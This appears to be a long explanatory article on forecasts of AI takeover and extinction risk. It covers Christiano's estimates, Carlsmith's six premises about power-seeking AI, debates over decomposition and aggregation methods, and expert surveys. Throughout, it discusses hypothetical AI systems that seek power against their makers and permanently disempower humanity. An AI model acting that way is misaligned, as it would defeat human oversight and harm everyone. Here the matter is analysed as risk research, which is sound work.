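People who survived a takeover might not last, since those who were useful to the AI in the first decade afterward could be in its way by the fifth. Even those who lived well would have lost what Christiano calls "human sovereignty and self-determination", which is why he considers takeover terrible whether or not people die. Takeover would permanently disempower humanity, as might the slow loss of influence through ordinary institutions.

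### Christiano's numbers, from 2023 to 2026

In 2023 Christiano published separate estimates for an AI takeover and for most people dying. He defined "most people" as more than half of humanity and "powerful AI" as AI that makes human labour obsolete.

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% |
| Most people die because of a takeover, within ten years of powerful AI | 11% |
| Most people die in that period for other reasons | 9% |
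| Humanity irreversibly ruins its future in some other way in that period | 15% |

The 22% consists of 15% for a takeover by AI that humans build and 7% for one by the smarter AI that such systems go on to build. Dividing the second row by the first gives the chance that most people die if there is a takeover:

P(most die | takeover) = 11% / 22% = 50%

This estimate is slightly rough, because the 11% leaves out deaths that come more than ten years after powerful AI. A reader calculated that if a further 3% covered takeovers in which most people died later, the probability that a takeover would kill most people would be 14% divided by 22%, or about 64%. So Christiano thought a takeover was about as likely as not to kill most people, or somewhat more likely. He thought people might survive mainly because AI might care about them slightly.

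Christiano thought there was a 20% chance that most people would die within ten years of powerful AI. Nearly half of that, the 9% in the table's third row, came from causes other than a takeover, such as more destructive wars or terrorism, which could happen even if AI systems always obeyed someone. Adding the 22%, 9% and 15% gives 46%, his overall estimate that humanity would irreversibly ruin its future in this period.

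He warned that these were guesses with "0.5 significant figures", and that he might say 33% one day and 66% another. Another researcher replied with broadly similar numbers, but suspected that the resemblance mostly showed how little we can learn from such numbers. That researcher imagined that many people would live reasonably well after about half of takeovers. Others are more pessimistic, and one published estimate is that about 89% of humanity would die on average if AI took over.

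In his September 2026 statement, Christiano put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. These figures imply that the annual risk rises, from 4% in the first year to an average of about 6% in each of the next two. He wrote that if people permanently lost control of a superintelligence, "most people could die", but didn't give a new probability for that.

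By November he sounded more worried. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk of takeover in the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and that there was maybe a one in three chance of superintelligence within that year unless the industry slowed down. The headline in Constantin's article gave the first figure as "about 10%", which is more precise than what he said. Even his earlier estimate of 4% is closer to 10% than to 1% when compared by ratio. He did say that the risk would be significantly above 10% if companies raced ahead without precautions.

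Christiano's 22% estimate in 2023 had no deadline, while his 15% estimate in 2026 covers three years, so the lower figure doesn't show that he has become more optimistic. His estimates for a world that takes no care are easier to compare. In 2023 he put the chance of a takeover at about 50% if nobody made any effort to avoid one. In November 2026 he said that developing AI in the fastest and easiest way would make it "something like a coin flip". The conditions aren't identical, but he seems to have changed his mind much less about how dangerous careless development is than about how soon the danger will arrive. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, notes that Christiano had long expected AI to develop gradually, which makes his new urgency more striking.

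### How malice would change the outcome

To take over, a malicious AI would have to overcome the same governments and rival AIs as an indifferent one, and hatred of people wouldn't give it more computers, better weapons or weaker opponents. Its motive would therefore affect its chances only indirectly. A malicious system might try harder, because an indifferent one could be content with its reward or accept a bargain. But open hostility might lead developers to shut it down sooner, and would give humans and other AIs a reason to unite against it. It isn't clear which effect would be larger.

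An AI's motive would matter much more once it had won, because nobody could then force it to consider anything except its own goals. If the chance of a takeover stayed at Christiano's 22%, but the chance that it killed most people rose from 50% to 90% because the AI wanted them dead, the overall chance of a takeover that kills most people would rise from 11% to about 20%. Without malice, the chance of a takeover would have to rise to about 40% to reach the same figure. The 90% is only an assumption, but any large change in how the AI treated people after winning would have a similar effect.

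Malice also affects whether an AI would meet the first of RAND's requirements, that it have extinction as an objective. A malicious AI that wanted everyone dead would have that objective from the start, while an indifferent one would adopt it only if it saw every survivor as a possible threat. An AI that wanted people to suffer might instead keep most of them alive, and a forecast that counted only deaths would then rate its takeover as less severe than one by an indifferent AI.

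## How forecasters build a probability of AI takeover

Christiano called his 2023 probabilities guesses. Because guesses are hard to argue with, some forecasters use *decomposition*. They split an outcome into events that would all have to happen, estimate the chance of each assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the results. The best-known example is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which Joseph Carlsmith wrote as a research analyst at Open Philanthropy.

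### Carlsmith's six premises

The argument concerns AI systems that Carlsmith calls "APS", for advanced, planning and strategically aware. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and they understand reasonably well what they could achieve by gaining power over people. A system could qualify without being an AGI, because it has to excel at only some tasks.

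These are his premises, with the probability he gave each one if the earlier ones are true:

1. *By 2070, it will be possible and financially feasible to build APS systems* (65%). This was his own forecast of AI progress, and he invited readers to substitute theirs.
2. *There will be strong incentives to build them* (80%). Planning helps with many of the jobs people want AI to do. Most of the other 20% is the chance that specialised systems, none of which plans in this sense, could do those jobs instead.
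3. *It will be much harder to build APS systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy* (40%). He expected it to be very difficult to make a system safe in every possible situation, but perhaps not so hard to make it safe in the situations it would really meet. He also expected testing to reveal many faults.
4. *Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage* (65%). That is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Companies and governments would have strong reasons to prevent such losses, and smaller incidents to learn from, but some developers would be careless.
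5. *This will grow until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered* (40%). He saw a very big difference between $1 trillion of damage and the loss of everything, but thought a world that had got this far would be in serious trouble.
6. *The disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe* (95%). He hadn't thought about this one very much. It would be false if the AI systems went on to create a good future.

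Multiplying gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051

or about 5%. The first five premises alone give 5.4%, which is the implied probability of a takeover, since the sixth only concerns how bad the takeover would be.

The total probability is sensitive to the inputs. Doubling the two 40% estimates alone raises it from 5% to 21%, and halving them lowers it to 1.3%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for his premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood, and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%.

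Carlsmith's figure leaves out catastrophes after 2070, misuse of AI by people, and misaligned systems that do harm without seeking power. It also leaves out power-seeking that doesn't fit his premises. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, even if there were no strong incentive to. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. The total still excludes misuse, so it is little help in judging Noah Smith's fear of bioterrorism.

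The second premise has become more likely, since companies now sell AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks. Raising its probability from 80% to 100% would increase the total only from 5.1% to 6.4%. The larger disagreements are about the other premises.

### How reviewers judged the premises

Open Philanthropy invited outside reviews, and Carlsmith published all but one, by an economist who declined, in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Nate Soares gave the most pessimistic numbers. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), he agreed that the risk was at least 5% but thought it was far higher.

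Open Philanthropy later paid for a review by superforecasters, recommending a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment, a company that sells their forecasts. The superforecasters first worked alone, then challenged one another on a shared platform, and updated their answers in May 2023. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2023) reports the medians.

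| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems feasible by 2070 | 65% | 85% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 100% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment much harder | 40% | 90% | 58% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% | 25% |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 40% |
| Product | 5% | 69% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters gave the first three premises a combined probability of 42%, compared with Carlsmith's 21%. But they gave the last three a combined probability of only 0.5%, compared with his 25%. They mostly expected people to build dangerous systems and then stop them from doing enormous harm.

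Soares expected the opposite. He thought few systems could do $1 trillion of damage without also being able to kill everyone, so the world might never get such a warning. He also thought governments would fail to act on one if it came. He described COVID-19 as a $10 trillion warning about pandemics, and was confident that it wouldn't lead to a worldwide ban on experiments that make viruses more dangerous. In his replies, Carlsmith found this example fairly compelling, but pointed to the reaction to much smaller nuclear disasters, such as Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. He imagined that a rogue AI that killed 50 million people might lead to research bans and threats of war against countries that broke them. OpenAI's decision to delay GPT-6.1 Astra shows that companies sometimes respond to far smaller incidents, though an international ban would be a much larger step.

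Carlsmith gives the last premise a probability of 95%, while the superforecasters give it 40%. He regards it as largely a question of ethics, on which he sees less reason to defer to people with good forecasting records. Using his figure in place of theirs raises the product of the superforecasters' probabilities from 0.2% to 0.5%.

He changed his estimate only a little in response to the superforecasters. Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him, their track records were mostly on shorter-range questions, and he already knew that many thoughtful people worried less than he did. He accepted that he should lower his estimate somewhat, because he would have become more worried if their numbers had been higher than his.

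### The dispute over long chains

Soares also objected to the method because people who want to look reasonably uncertain tend to choose probabilities near 50%. Multiplying *n* such probabilities gives about 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between these figures, and Soares worried that it came mostly from how Carlsmith had divided up the argument.

Carlsmith had tried to guard against this with a shorter version of the argument. Its three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, also multiply to about 5%. The match is weak reassurance, because he was used to the six premises by then and deliberately kept his probabilities consistent between the two versions.

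Yudkowsky calls the problem the multiple-stage fallacy. *Multiple-Stage Fallacy*, an online article, illustrates it with his example of Donald Trump's first campaign. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Trump had to pass to become the Republican candidate, gave him at best a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's numbers implied at most a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put it at 75%.

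Silver's 2% may have been a fair estimate in August, since Trump's success surprised many people. The mistake was to think that Trump would still have only an even chance at the fifth stage after winning the first four. When people imagine a surprising event, they find it hard to change their minds as much as they would if it happened. Yudkowsky thinks people should avoid the method altogether.

A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a takeover needs three steps, and each looks like an even bet. Multiplying gives 12.5%. But suppose all three depend on whether advanced AI is hard to control, and there is a 50% chance that it is. If it is hard to control, each step has a 90% chance of happening, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Each step still has a 50% chance when considered alone, but the chance of all three is

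0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 36.5%

Anyone who saw the first step happen should suspect that AI is hard to control and raise the probability of the second step to 82%. If the second step happened too, the probability of the third should rise to 89%. Multiplying 50%, 82% and 89% gives 36.5% again, so multiplication works as long as forecasters estimate each probability assuming the earlier steps happened. A reader of *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a fictional debate about AI risk, jokingly called rejecting the multiplication itself the "multiple stage fallacy fallacy".

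Alternative routes raise the total further. If a second, unrelated route to takeover has a 20% chance, the chance that at least one of the two routes leads to takeover is 1 − (0.635 × 0.8), or 49%. A listed stage may also turn out to be unnecessary, as when Trump won enough delegates to avoid the convention fight that Silver had listed last. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* calls Carlsmith's model conjunctive, because all six conditions must hold, and Soares's disjunctive, because any one of several conditions could cause a catastrophe. Carlsmith doubts that most of the risk comes from routes his premises miss, since nearly every story of AI catastrophe includes enormous damage followed by disempowerment. He was more open to the point about correlation, and told Soares that he had been thinking about linking his fourth and fifth premises more closely.

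Forecasters can make the opposite mistake by not dividing up the outcome at all. In the discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith warned that this can hide how many things have to happen. For instance, someone who pictures a hostile AI releasing a plague might put the chance of extinction at 70%. But RAND's team listed four things such an AI would need. If each had a 70% chance given the earlier ones, the chance of all four would be 24%.

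*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the same error in reverse, where a long list of routes to disaster can make it look too likely. Ten independent routes with a 5% chance each give a total chance of about 40%. But if every route requires an AI that can defeat the world's governments, the routes will tend to succeed or fail together, and the total could be much closer to 5%.

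Arguments for doom can also rest on a long chain of conditions. Soares described someone who thinks that to survive, humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research community. If the probabilities of these conditions are 50%, 75% and 60%, multiplying them gives only a 22.5% chance of survival. The numbers illustrate how such an argument feels and are not his own estimates. Carlsmith replied that people might survive even if some of the conditions weren't met, for instance if alignment was easy enough for a less competent community to solve.

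One character in *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy* says that two dozen things will change between weak AI, which people can correct, and AI too strong to correct, and that getting them all right on the first try seems hopeless. If each change had an independent 95% chance of going well, there would be a 29% chance that all 24 did. For a 90% chance overall, each would need a 99.6% chance. The other character replies that the same reasoning would have ruled out AI image generators, which had to learn to draw hands, birds and pleasing colours, but succeeded because these weren't separate problems.

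Developers' track records can help forecasters judge whether problems are separate. A reader of the debate suggested that we should expect a team that fixed three problems only after each appeared to miss the fourth as well, and have a little more confidence in a team that prevented all three. Developers discovered most of the serious incidents of 2026 after they had happened, which isn't encouraging by that test.

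### Where reference classes start

Decomposition focuses on the details of one scenario. Many forecasters first look at how often similar things have happened. They take a starting rate from a set of past cases, called a *reference class*, and then adjust it for what is different this time.

If something has never happened, its past rate is zero, but few people would call it impossible. One old remedy is Laplace's rule of succession. After an event has happened *k* times in *n* cases, the rule gives the chance that it will happen in the next case as

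(k + 1) / (n + 2)

The rule assumes that every possible rate is equally likely before any cases are counted. The table applies it to four reference classes and adds an estimate of natural extinction risk. The counts of warnings, technologies and conquests are made up to show the method.

| Reference class | Cases | Starting rate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural extinction of humanity | An existing estimate | 0.01% per century |
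| Warnings that the world will end | 0 of 100 came true | 1% |
| Technologies that changed the whole economy | 0 of 24 caused extinction | 4% |
| Societies facing much better-armed invaders | 7 of 10 lost their independence | 67% |
| Other human species that lived alongside ours | 4 of 4 died out | 83% |

*Past predictions of doom* favour the sceptics, because people have predicted the end of the world for centuries and it hasn't come. But any list of such predictions contains only failures, since nobody would be left to record a success. Some warnings may also have helped prevent what they predicted. Carlsmith writes that in 1950 he would have expected more countries to build and use nuclear weapons than have. A narrower reference class is one person's earlier predictions. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* examines Yudkowsky's old writing, and its author thought less of his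 track record afterwards. That is a reason to trust his probability estimate less, but it doesn't refute arguments that other people can check.

Past extinctions can support either a low or a high probability of AI takeover. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that natural causes such as asteroids and volcanoes have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying humanity in a century. That is a reasonable starting point for natural disasters, but AI isn't one. FRI's concerned forecasters started from cases like the extinction of other kinds of human. At least four were alive within the last 100,000 years and none survives, though researchers disagree about how far our ancestors were responsible. Carlsmith finds such comparisons suggestive but far from airtight. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never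 controlled what happens to mice. People can also shape the AI they build, whereas chimpanzees had no say in how humans evolved.

The reference class of new technologies gives a low rate, but the rate depends on which technologies count as similar to AI. If the class included every invention in history, the rate would be close to zero. If it included only inventions that could make plans against their makers, it might be empty, and Laplace's rule would give 50%.

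*Conquest* gives a high rate of takeover. Small Spanish forces, helped by many local allies and disease, brought down the Aztec and Inca empires, though Ethiopia defeated an Italian invasion in 1896 and stayed independent for decades. In all these cases the invader had already decided to attack, so their rate can't serve as the overall chance of an AI takeover. It is a better starting point for Carlsmith's fifth premise, which concerns whether systems already seeking power would succeed. Most conquered peoples also survived, often after terrible losses, so conquest is better evidence about takeover than about extinction.

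The starting rate still matters after forecasters have seen the same evidence. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so 1% is odds of 1 to 99 and 67% is about 2 to 1. Suppose two forecasters, one starting at 1% and the other at 67%, agree that a new finding is five times as likely if AI will take over as if it won't. Each multiplies their odds by five, which moves the first to about 5% and the second to about 91%.

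Carlsmith had two general doubts about his own argument. His picture of the future was very specific, and he felt that such pictures usually turn out to be wrong. Also, most of the people he discussed AI risk with were already worried about it. He tried to allow for both in his probabilities, but said this was difficult.

### Conditional forecasts

The chance of an AI takeover depends on whether anyone builds an AI that could attempt one. Forecasters can separate the two questions by estimating the chance of a takeover if such an AI is built, which is called a *conditional forecast*. FRI's participants made similar forecasts for each crux. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) distinguishes p(doom), usually the chance of human extinction this century, from p(doom | TAI), the chance of extinction once transformative AI arrives. It defines transformative AI as AI that does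 every economically valuable task better than people.

Two forecasters can give the same probability of an AI takeover and still disagree about how dangerous AGI is. Suppose one thinks AGI has a 90% chance of arriving by 2070, and that a takeover has a 20% chance of happening if it does. The other thinks AGI has a 30% chance of arriving by then, and that a takeover has a 60% chance of happening if it does. Assuming that no takeover happens without AGI, both would put the probability of a takeover at 18%. If AGI arrived next year, the first would raise the estimate to 20% and the second to 60%.

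The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's argument also made a forecast of this kind. They gave AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2070 and, if it did, a 6% chance that out-of-control AGI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Multiplying these gives 2.4%, which excludes any catastrophe from AGI built after 2070. This is consistent with their 1% for Carlsmith's argument, which has an earlier deadline and covers only one route to catastrophe. Their 80% chance of APS systems by 2070 is odder, because it is twice their figure for AGI. Carlsmith points out that the two have different definitions, but questions whether that explains such a large gap.

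McAleese uses Bostrom's distinction between state risks and step risks, which helps explain why it is useful to condition estimates on the arrival of AI. A *state risk* accumulates for as long as people are exposed to it, so a danger of 1% a year adds up to about 40% over 50 years. A *step risk* comes with a single transition, such as the creation of the first superintelligence. Delay increases a state risk but could reduce a step risk if people use the time to prepare.

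Forecasters may also assume different amounts of preparation without saying so. Ord put the chance that unaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe this century at about 10%, but he assumed people would work hard to prevent it. In 2022, McAleese guessed 50% if superintelligence had arrived that year, and perhaps 90% or more if nobody had worked on alignment. One person could hold all three estimates without contradiction. Soares's estimate also depends on preparation, since he would give humanity much better odds if AGI arrived after 2070.

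A conditional forecast estimates the risk of AI takeover if a policy is adopted, which can differ from the policy's effect on that risk. Suppose governments would agree to pause AI development only after an AI had nearly taken over. The risk could then be higher in a world with a pause than in one without, even if the pause reduced it. To judge the policy, a forecaster would have to compare worlds with and without a pause that were equally dangerous before governments acted.

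### Combining many people's estimates

When forecasters give different probabilities, someone has to decide how to combine them. For example, three forecasters might put the chance of an AI takeover at 0.1%, 10% and 50%.

- The *mean* is their sum divided by three, which is 20%.
- The *median* is the middle answer, which is 10%.
- The *geometric mean of odds* is 4.6%.

To get the last figure, we convert each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiply the three together, take the cube root, and convert back:

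³√(0.001 × 0.111 × 1) = 0.048

0.048 / 1.048 = 4.6%

The same three people have therefore produced a figure of one in five, one in ten or less than one in twenty, depending on the method. Someone reading a headline about "the experts' estimate" needs to know which method the study used.

The methods respond differently to extreme answers. If the most sceptical forecaster says 0.001% instead of 0.1%, the mean and the median hardly change, but the geometric mean of odds falls to 1%. If the most worried forecaster says 95% instead of 50%, the mean rises to 35% and the geometric mean of odds to 11%, while the median stays at 10%.

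The mean is right if one of the three forecasters is correct and we have no idea which. The median is a good choice when some people may have misread the question or typed a wrong number. The geometric mean of odds treats the gap between 0.1% and 0.01% as a serious disagreement. It also responds sensibly when everyone learns the same thing. If all three forecasters multiply their odds by five, the combined odds also go up fivefold, which isn't generally true of the mean.

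No method of averaging can remove an error that every forecaster shares. If three people all believed the same essay, their agreement is little more evidence than one person's opinion. This is one reason to collect answers separately before a discussion, as Good Judgment did, although the discussion can also correct mistakes.

Another difficulty is that multiplying the median estimates for each step of an argument can give a different result from taking the median of people's overall probabilities. Suppose three people judge a two-step argument. One gives the steps 80% and 10%, another gives them 10% and 80%, and the third gives both 10%. Their overall probabilities are 8%, 8% and 1%, with a median of 8%. But the median for each step is 10%, and multiplying those medians gives only 1%.

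Something similar may explain why the superforecasters' medians for the six premises multiply to 0.2%, while their median for the whole argument was 1%. They may also have thought the premises were more closely connected than their separate answers implied. The spread of individual answers could help tell these explanations apart, but anyone who uses the superforecasters' figures has to choose between two results that differ by a factor of five.

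## What surveys, tournaments and automated forecasts say

To estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, researchers usually ask each member of a group for a single number and report the median, rather than multiplying the probabilities of separate premises as Carlsmith did. Those medians range from well below 1% to more than 60%, and much of the spread comes from differences in the questions and in who answered them.

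The oldest study discussed here is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran in 2022. Experts and superforecasters estimated the chances of a range of disasters and tried to persuade one another. FRI now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the American public. FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results of LEAP's ninth round, from May and June 2026.

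AI Impacts, a project led by Katja Grace, conducts the longest-running survey of AI researchers. Its paper *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* came out in September 2026, but the researchers answered the survey in December 2024.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study in which a group at MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds in late 2025. The experts answered anonymously, read one another's reasons and could then revise their answers. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who work on threats to humanity's survival, surveyed attendees and published the answers of the 59 who agreed to it.

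The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a website that reports the median forecast of four leading AI models.

Results in this table are medians unless marked otherwise. A "global catastrophe" means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

| Study | Who answered, and when | Event | Deadline | Result |
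|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament | AI experts and superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | 2100 | Experts 3%, superforecasters 0.38% |
| 2022 tournament | The same | AI causes a global catastrophe | 2100 | Experts 12%, superforecasters 2.1% |
| AI Impacts | Published AI researchers, December 2024 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | 10% (mean 18.3%) |
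| Saeri and colleagues | 272 AI experts, late 2025 | One kind of AI risk causes over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm to society | Late 2030 | Mean of at least 10% for 18 of 24 risks |
| Summit survey | 59 people working on existential risk, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | 2100 | 25% (mean 34%) |
| LEAP | AI experts, May–June 2026 | An AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 2050 | 62% |
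| LEAP | The same | AI causes a global catastrophe | 2030, 2050, 2100 | 0.3%, 2%, 5% |
| AIRO | Four AI models, 10 September 2026 | AI causes a global catastrophe | 2030, 2050, 2100 | 0.47%, 6%, 12.3% |

### How the thresholds change the answer

The highest and lowest figures in the table, 62% and 0.3%, come from the same expert panel in the same survey. They are consistent because one is for an accident that kills 50 people and the other is for the death of more than 800 million, with deadlines 20 years apart.

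The Delphi study used a threshold between these two. According to MIT FutureTech, which published a chart of the results, experts had 100 points to spread over five levels of harm for each risk, from negligible to catastrophic. They had to assume that nobody would introduce new safety measures specific to AI. These were the average probabilities of catastrophic harm for the five risks they judged most severe:

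- *Dangerous capabilities*, such as deception or weapons design, whoever or whatever uses them: 21.5%
- *Weapons and cyberattacks*: 21.0%
- *Power centralisation*: 18.0%
- *Competitive dynamics*, meaning a race that leads developers to release unsafe systems: 16.6%
- *False information*: 12.8%

The first figure is about 70 times the LEAP experts' 0.3% probability of a global catastrophe by 2030. But the Delphi study counted a loss of $100 billion as catastrophic even if nobody died, so Hurricane Katrina would have qualified on cost alone.

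LEAP's smaller event has the same $100 billion threshold, so it makes a fairer comparison. LEAP's experts gave it a 62% chance of happening by 2050 and, if it did, a one in four chance of happening by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about 16%, close to the Delphi figures, so most of the seventyfold gap disappears when the events are of similar size. The match is rough because 50 deaths are also enough to meet LEAP's threshold, and the Delphi experts judged each risk separately.

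Any threshold that can be met by either deaths or financial losses implies an exchange rate between them. LEAP's threshold of 50 deaths or $100 billion works out at $2 billion per death, and the Delphi study's threshold of one million deaths or $100 billion works out at $100,000. One of AIRO's thresholds is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion, which is $2.2 million per death. At that rate, $100 billion is equivalent to about 45,000 deaths, so LEAP's threshold is easier to reach through deaths and the Delphi study's through financial losses. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their own criteria might not be equally severe, and suggest that a lasting global dictatorship, which also counted as catastrophic, might belong with 100 million deaths instead of one million.

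It would also be a mistake to add the Delphi risks together. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ = 85%

But the categories overlap. A biological weapon designed with AI's help could count as both a weapon and a dangerous capability. If the risks overlapped completely, their combined probability would be no higher than the largest single figure, 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for the combined probability, and they warn readers not to infer that it is high.

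The experts also considered a world in which governments and companies took practical, cost-effective precautions. The average estimate for AI misalignment fell by eight percentage points to 9%, and the average for dangerous capabilities fell by ten points to 12%. With precautions, the experts on average thought misalignment slightly less likely to cause a catastrophe of this size than some ordinary hazards, such as environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%). However, the instructions didn't list the precautions, so each expert may have imagined different ones.

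### Extinction, disempowerment or both

AI Impacts asked researchers how likely progress in AI was to wipe out humanity or lead to a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Someone could answer 10% while expecting everyone to survive under the rule of machines. The question also has no deadline, so the answer may include disasters centuries away.

The summit survey also combined extinction and disempowerment in one question, which respondents interpreted in different ways. One put extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment was a significant possibility, and not necessarily a bad one. Another wouldn't call it disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence after humans as we know them had gone. The question didn't mention AI, so a nuclear war that ended civilisation would count. The median answer of 25% is therefore not strictly an estimate of AI risk,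 although most respondents probably had AI in mind.

A global catastrophe is easier to define, but a peaceful takeover wouldn't count as one. AIRO avoids this problem by asking the models separately about AI-enabled human disempowerment.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the project asked about outcomes like extinction in four ways. One version covers only the next 100 years, and another asks about "extremely bad outcomes", with extinction as an example. In 2023 the median was 5% for three of the versions and 10% for the fourth, so the wording made less difference than one might expect. But these versions all ask about roughly the same disaster, and the studies in the table don't.

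### Did researchers become twice as worried?

The median answer to AI Impacts' main question rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024. The mean rose much less, which suggests that researchers did not become twice as worried. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a mean of 16.2% for 2023, and the 2024 mean was 18.3%.

The median can jump like this because people tend to answer in round numbers. If many say 5% and many say 10%, the median moves from 5% to 10% once slightly more than half answer 10% or higher. Korzekwa and other AI Impacts researchers reported that between 38% and 51% of researchers did so in 2023, depending on the wording. The Hungarian news site Portfolio reported a figure of 51% across three versions of the question in 2024. If a few more researchers had answered below 10% that year, the headline figure might still have been 5%. The rise is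 probably real, but it is better described as a modest shift than as a doubling.

Portfolio also reports that AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10%. It analysed 1,580 of these after removing people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because AI Impacts looked for people who had published in six conferences and journals where those companies now publish less. The answers also came before the attack on Hugging Face and the coding agents that changed Noah Smith's mind. The results were the newest published of their kind in September 2026, but they describe what researchers thought almost two years earlier.

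The researchers' combined estimate gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. For the automation of every occupation, the estimate didn't reach 50% until 2098. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the 56-year gap is strange, and the survey report doesn't fully explain it. This shows how much researchers' forecasts of AI can depend on the framing of the question.

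### How the choice of people matters

Most people at the summit had decided to work on existential risk because they thought it was high. In an online discussion of the results, one critic said the organisers had chosen guests partly for their agreement with a particular set of ideas, given them essays promoting those ideas, and then surveyed them. The organiser agreed about the selection of guests but thought the essays had less influence, because many people had probably answered before reading them. Even within this group, answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine of the 59 said 70% or more.

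People who attend events about AI risk can be even more worried about it than specialists. Before a public event at Harvard University about existential risk from AI, the audience gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a question adapted from AI Impacts. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the difference from AI researchers partly to self-selection, since people who go to such an event are likely to be worried already. The question was also worded slightly differently, asking about AI whose development was "unimpeded".

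Surveying different experts can make opinion appear to move in an unexpected direction. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts gave an AI-caused global catastrophe a 5% chance by 2050 and a 12% chance by 2100. In 2026, LEAP's experts gave it 2% and 5%. A real fall in concern would be surprising, because AI had become far more capable in the meantime. The two groups consist of different people, so the comparison doesn't show that anyone changed their mind.

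The tournament's superforecasters were less worried about AI than about nuclear weapons, which they gave a 4% chance of causing a global catastrophe by 2100. Their disagreement with the experts led FRI to set up its later project on the cruxes of AI risk. But individuals disagreed with each other much more than the groups' medians differed. Excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90% of the tournament's forecasts of extinction from AI ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

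A researcher can think extinction is fairly likely and still worry more about another risk. In the AI Impacts survey, 83% of respondents said that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years. Around 70% said the same about dangerous groups using AI to make tools such as engineered viruses, and 46% said so about a powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

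Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports an even larger contrast. Asked an open question about what worried them most, 3% of AI researchers named the existential threat, compared with 11% for malicious use and 9% for misinformation. The organisation calls this a corrective to media hype. The survey is good evidence of researchers' priorities, but they could have given the same answers whether they put the risk of extinction at 0.1% or 10%, just as someone with a 10% risk of a fatal illness in old age might worry more about losing their job this year.

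A smaller poll suggests that misuse was still the greater worry after the incidents of summer 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, the publication Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers in early October. Most thought the main dangers came from how people would use AI and from its effects on society. But 30.4% found it very plausible that a self-improving system would be a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3% found it somewhat plausible. The sample is so small that these percentages could easily be off by several points, and the term "major risk" is vague.

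### Slow and rapid progress

In its ninth round, LEAP asked for forecasts conditional on two scenarios for AI in 2030. In the *slow* scenario, AI is no more than a capable assistant to human workers. In the *rapid* scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. Such a system would be more capable than most definitions of AGI require.

These are the median expert's probabilities of a global catastrophe caused by AI:

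| By the end of | Slow progress | No assumption | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% |

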